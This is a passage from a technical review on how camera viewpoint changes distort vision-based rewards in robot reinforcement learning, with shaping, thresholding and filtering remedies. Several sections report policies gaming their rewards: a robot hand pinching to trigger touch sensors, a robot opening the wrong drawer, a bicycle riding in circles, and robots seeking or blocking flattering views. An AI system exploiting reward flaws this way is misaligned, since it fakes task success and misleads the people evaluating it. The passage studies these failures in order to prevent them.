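Much of the evidence that camera geometry helps with new viewpoints comes from policies. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of rays to three types of policy on six simulated tasks. Success rates rose in all 18 combinations, but by very different amounts. One policy, ACT, improved from 33.6% to 60.6% at lifting an object but only from 28.7% to 29.7% at rolling a ball.

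The gains were largest when the researchers also varied the positions of the robot and the table. When these stayed fixed, a policy without rays could partly infer the camera's position from the background. A reward model fine-tuned at one workbench might learn the same shortcut and fail when someone moves the bench. Jiang and colleagues also found that policies without rays needed several times as many training cameras to match the success rate of policies with rays.

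Knowing the geometry seems to matter less when the camera stays still. *AxisGuide* tests Jiang and colleagues' method on a real robot with one fixed camera. The rays raised success from 83% to 87% at moving a toy grape and from 33% to 40% at closing a pot, but lowered it from 37% to 23% at turning a pot upright. Each figure comes from 30 attempts.

Any benefit to reward models is still an inference, and it may be smaller than for policies. A policy has to turn what the camera shows into movements relative to the robot's base, so it needs the camera's position and orientation relative to that base. Progress in putting a cube on a plate, for example, depends mainly on where the cube is relative to the plate, which a reward model can sometimes estimate without the location of the robot's base.

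*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents CamVLA, which estimates the camera's position and orientation from the image, so it needs no camera calibration once the policy is in use. It learns to do this from calibrated cameras during training. In simulation, it raised the success rate of the policy π0 from unfamiliar viewpoints from 33.2% to 51.4%, close to the 52.3% it reached when given the true camera orientation.

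On a real robot with the camera moved 15° around the base, CamVLA raised success from 16.0% to 29.3%, still far below its 79.0% from the original position. Its estimates of the camera's position were wrong by 27 cm on average, but this didn't directly affect the robot's movements. CamVLA predicts how far the gripper should move relative to the camera, and converting that into a movement of the robot requires only the camera's orientation. The position errors would affect a reward model that used these estimates to compute rays, because each ray's moment depends on the camera's position.

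*VIEWPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry only as a training target. The policy learns to imitate demonstrations filmed by one fixed outside camera and a wrist camera, and to predict the positions and orientations of the gripper and the object relative to the outside camera. The labels for these predictions come from simulated scenes, and the object labels also come from automatic analysis of the real demonstrations. In use, the policy receives only colour images.

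In simulation, predicting the positions of both the object and the gripper raised success from unfamiliar viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4%. Predicting only the object's position raised it to 55.2%, and predicting only the gripper's raised it to 45.2%. In real trials from four new viewpoints, the full method succeeded in 109 of 160 attempts, compared with 5 for ordinary imitation and 49 for the best alternative, which added artificially generated views to the training data.

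The same training target could suit a reward model, since progress often depends on the positions of the gripper and the object. It would also discourage the model from basing its score on the arm's movement without accounting for whether the object moved with it. The ViewPACT experiments cover only policies, so they don't show whether a reward model trained this way would give consistent scores across cameras.

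## What viewpoint errors do to the policy being trained

In an early trial, researchers trained a robot on rewards from a camera they had moved. *See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presented TAVI, which teaches a four-fingered robot hand from one demonstration. The hand starts by replaying the recorded movements, and reinforcement learning adds corrections to them. The policy receives camera images and touch readings, but the reward uses images alone. The reward rises as the embeddings of the last 10 frames of an attempt get closer to the embedding of the demonstration's last frame.

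For one task, lifting a bowl off a stack, the researchers retrained the policy at several new camera positions. They kept the old demonstration, so the reward compared images from each new viewpoint with a goal image from the old one.

| Camera movement | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| 2 cm | 6 |
| 2–10 cm | 2 |
| 12 cm and a change of orientation | 1 |

With so few attempts, the drop from 9 to 6 could be chance, but the drop to 2 is unlikely to be. A version that used only touch, for both the policy and the reward, succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, so the hand did worse with the larger camera movements than with no camera.

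Guzey and colleagues explain that their encoder hadn't learned to give consistent embeddings across views, so the reward no longer matched success. The corrections the policy could learn for this task included shifting the arm sideways. If the camera moves sideways, the image closest to the goal may be one where the arm has also shifted and misses the bowls. The policy also received its images from the moved camera, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

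The paper suggests adding touch to the reward as one remedy, but in its main experiments, doing so cut average success over six tasks from 73% to 35%. The robot hand could earn reward by pinching its fingers together to set off the touch sensors.

Newer camera tests usually involve a policy that has finished training, so they don't involve a reward. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), X-VLA, a policy that works from images and instructions, succeeded in 101 of 120 attempts with the outside camera turned by 2°, and in 10 of 120 with it turned by 10°. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested the same policy with camera changes at a quarter of the benchmark's usual strength. Success fell from 68.2% to 36.0% when the camera changed before the task started, and to 51.7% when it changed mid-task.

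A policy this sensitive could fail in a trial like TAVI's even with a perfect reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to move only the reward model's camera during training and leave the policy's input alone. MARVL's policies take exact coordinates as input instead of images, but each one trained with a fixed camera.

### How training turns a wrong score into behaviour

Some errors in the reward have no effect on the final policy, and others grow into habits. Methods that fine-tune an existing policy often add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If the original policy produces outcome x with probability P₀(x), the best policy under this penalty produces it with probability

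P(x) = P₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the outcome's reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A view offset that adds the same amount to every outcome multiplies every term by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels it. An offset that favours one outcome does not cancel.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to successes, 0.2 to ordinary failures and 0.6 to failures that end in a flattering view. In the original policy's attempts, these outcomes make up 20%, 70% and 10%. With β = 0.4, training changes the shares to 48%, 37% and 15%. The share of successes more than doubles, but flattering failures also become more common because they score higher than the ordinary failures they replace.

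In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with an error unrelated to viewpoint. They fine-tuned a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. With the simulator's own completion signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. When they ran the Robometer-trained policies on a real arm, success was 17.5%, compared with 10.8% for the original policy, but wrong-drawer failures were 24.2%, compared with 8.3%, an increase that the success rate alone would not have revealed.

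Robometer's scores separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures made little progress and scored low, but they barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more common if it outscores the attempts it can replace, and that engineers can check for this before training by scoring the original policy's attempts. The predictions from this check were correct in all nine of their studies. Engineers could look for view errors the same way, by grouping failures according to the view in which they end and checking whether any group scores well above the rest.

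### Cameras moved by others and cameras moved by the robot

When a person bumps a tripod, a mount vibrates or software switches between cameras, the change of view doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the resulting reward jitter is noise. Training needs more attempts to average it out, but the robot can't exploit it to earn more reward.

A lasting camera shift adds a bias to the reward. A constant bias does no harm if every attempt has the same length. If attempts end on success, a positive bias at every step favours slow attempts, and a negative one favours ending early. A bias that varies with the state can change where the reward is highest, as may have happened with the bowls.

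If the camera is knocked during training, algorithms that learn from stored attempts face a further problem. Li and colleagues, for example, compute each reward before storing it. If the camera moved halfway through training, the stored data would contain different rewards for the same behaviour, and the policy would tend to favour whatever it had been doing under the view that produced higher rewards.

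A robot with a camera on its wrist can change the view by moving. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) deliberately rewards a robot for bringing an object into the top centre of its wrist image, because another policy grasps best from that view. A reward model that scores some views higher than others can accidentally reward the robot for seeking those views. A robot can also change what a fixed camera sees by blocking it, as the simulated hand did when it only seemed to grasp objects.

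The size of the incentive depends on how the score enters the reward. If a view raises the score by 0.2 and the reward includes the raw score at every step, a robot that holds that view indefinitely gains an extra 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, far more than a single success bonus of 1. Giving the score a weight of 0.05, as MARVL does, reduces the total to 1, which still equals the bonus.

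Rewarding only improvements in the score doesn't solve the problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A robot with a wrist camera could similarly collect 0.2 each time it moved into the higher-scoring view and lose nothing when it left.

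### Potential-based shaping

The cure is to charge for the way back. Choose a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. At each step from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. They also proved that if an added reward lacks this form, it can make a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks, unless one assumes more about the task.

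The reason is that the added rewards cancel in pairs. Over an endless attempt with a bounded potential, their discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

which depends only on where the robot started. In any state s, the shaping lowers the long-term value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. As Klassen points out, this holds for the values of any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

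The theorem requires that Φ depend only on the state and that F use the same γ as the objective. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and Φ must be 0 there.

A wrist camera can satisfy the first condition even when the reward model handles viewpoint badly. The arm's joints determine the camera's position, so a score that depends on viewpoint is still a function of the robot's state. If the reward model takes video, the state also has to include the recent frames. When someone else moves the camera, the score depends on a variable outside the robot's state, but the cancellation still works because it holds for any sequence of scores. The changes of view then add noise to individual rewards without biasing the total.

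Suppose a robot moves from a view with a score of 0.5 to one with a score of 0.7 and back, while the state of the task doesn't change. With γ = 0.99, the added rewards are +0.193 and −0.205. Discounting the second gives a total of −0.00995, exactly what the robot would get by staying in the first view for both steps, so it gains nothing by moving.

The factor γ inside F matters, as Tan and colleagues show for Robo-Dopamine, which uses its progress estimate as Φ. Leaving γ out gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whose discounted total is

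−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The second part rewards the robot for staying wherever the score is high. The table shows the reward each form gives a robot for holding a view that raises the score by 0.2, with γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1.

| Form of the added reward | Total gain from the view |
|---|---|
| Raw score at every step | 20 |
| Plain difference | 0.2 |
| Potential-based difference | 0 |

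On three real tasks, Robo-Dopamine's policies succeeded in 85.0% of attempts with potential-based shaping and 41.3% without it. Tan and colleagues report that without shaping, the robot reached a good-enough state and stayed there. They didn't test whether the wrist cameras contributed to this by making the state look better than it was.

Shaping protects the policy only to the extent that the task reward R describes the task accurately. On real robots, Robo-Dopamine has no separate success signal and sets R to 1 when its own progress estimate reaches 0.95. A robot at a true progress of 0.80 could therefore collect that reward by finding a view that raises the estimate by 0.15. If a system has no task reward besides the visual score, the theorem gives no protection, because every policy is optimal when R = 0 and preserving the optimal policies rules nothing out.

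Viewpoint errors can also affect the policy when attempts stop after a fixed number of steps. After T steps, the sum of rewards still contains the discounted final potential, γᵀΦ(s_T), so the robot is rewarded for ending where the camera view raises Φ. With 100 steps and γ = 0.99, a view offset of 0.2 at the end adds about 0.07 to the sum. Setting the final potential to 0 removes this term.

The theorem also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. A potential with many view offsets still rewards the robot for wrong actions during training.

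### Differencing turns a jump into a spike

Taking differences removes any constant offset, since it appears in both scores, but a change in the offset still affects the rewards. DiTaR rewards the change in its score over four steps. If switching to a new camera position lowers that score by 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the next four rewards are each −0.1, because each compares a score from after the switch with one from before it. Rewards then return to normal, although the camera is still in its new position. DiTaR computes each score from several frames, so the effect of a real switch would probably spread over more steps.

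In a 200-step task, steady progress raises a perfectly accurate progress score by only 0.02 every four steps. The spike is five times as large and has the opposite sign. The training algorithm cannot distinguish it from a fall in the score caused by the robot dropping the object.

Repeated switching is worse. If the camera alternates every five steps between two views whose scores differ by 0.1, the raw score has a standard deviation of 0.05 around its average. The four-step difference cycles through −0.1 for four steps, 0 for one, +0.1 for four and 0 for one, so its standard deviation is about 0.09. Differencing removes the lasting offset but nearly doubles the variation caused by switching.

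When two cameras run at once, the system could avoid the spike by using the same camera for both scores in each difference. But the rewards would no longer cancel when the robot returns to where it started. In the earlier toy cosine example, advancing from half to three quarters of the task raises the score by 0.153 from camera A, while moving back lowers it by only 0.136 from camera B. A robot that could choose the camera would gain 0.017 each time it went forwards under A and backwards under B.

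### Thresholds, moving averages and Kalman filters

Another option is to clean up the score before using it as a reward. MARVL passes its similarity score c through a soft threshold:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(c − θ)))

Zhou and colleagues set θ at the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the robot moves at random. Scores well below θ give almost no reward, so a robot can't build up a large total from weak matches. Without the threshold, learning was slower on one task and collapsed on another.

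The threshold suppresses view offsets when c is far below θ and magnifies them when c is close to θ. If c is 0.10 below θ, an offset of 0.03 leaves the reward below 0.001. If c is 0.03 below θ, an offset of 0.06 raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.95. A lasting camera shift can also remove most of a reward the robot has earned. If the shift lowers all scores by 0.05, a score that was 0.02 above θ gives a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.88.

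A moving average works on changes over time instead. It keeps a running value m and updates it with each new score x:

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ

In the toy example, the halfway point scores 0.447 from camera A and 0.333 from camera B, a swing of 0.114. Switching every five steps gives the average time to close 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the gap to the current camera's score before the next switch. The swing settles at

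0.114 × (1 − 0.9⁵) / (1 + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.029

so about three quarters of the jitter disappears. The bias remains, because the running value hovers around 0.390, which is 0.057 below camera A's score. If the system stays with camera B, the running value covers half the distance to the new score in seven steps and nearly all of it in time.

Smoothing also delays the reward for progress. When the score rises steadily, this average lags it by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 steps, or 4.5% of a 200-step task. A weight of 0.98 on the past would shrink the swing to 0.006 but raise the delay to 49 steps. The robot would then receive part of the reward for a successful grasp while doing something else.

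A Kalman filter chooses the weights from a model of how the true value changes and how noisy the measurements are. In its simplest form, it treats progress as a random walk and corrects its estimate m by a fraction K of the latest error:

new m = m + K(x − m)

With constant noise levels, K settles to a fixed value and the filter becomes a moving average with weight 1 − K on the previous estimate. K settles at 0.1 when the variance of the measurements is 90 times the variance of a single step of progress. The model assumes that errors average zero and are independent from one step to the next. View offsets break both assumptions because an offset lasts as long as the view does.

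An engineer could add the offset to the filter as another unknown. But the score gives only the sum of progress and offset, so the filter would need other information to separate them, such as exactly when the camera switched. A sudden jump in the score at that moment is more likely to come from the camera than from the task.

Zhou and colleagues compared a moving average, a Kalman filter and a threshold for cleaning up MARVL's reward. Policies eventually learned with all three. The moving average sometimes responded late to sudden progress. The Kalman filter was more sensitive to its settings, and training with it converged less consistently across tasks. The threshold gave the most uniform results, so MARVL uses it. The paper shows learning curves but no summary numbers. It doesn't report moving the camera in this comparison, so the results are little evidence of which method works best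 when the view changes.

All three methods take only the score as input. A camera switch and a dropped cup can cause the same fall in the score, so enough smoothing to hide one will also hide the other. An encoder takes the image as input, where the two events look different, so it can be trained to respond only to the cup. If an encoder cut the swing in the toy example from 0.114 to 0.02 around camera A's score, the same moving average would leave a swing of 0.005 and a bias of 0.01. A weaker filter with a shorter delay would then be enough.
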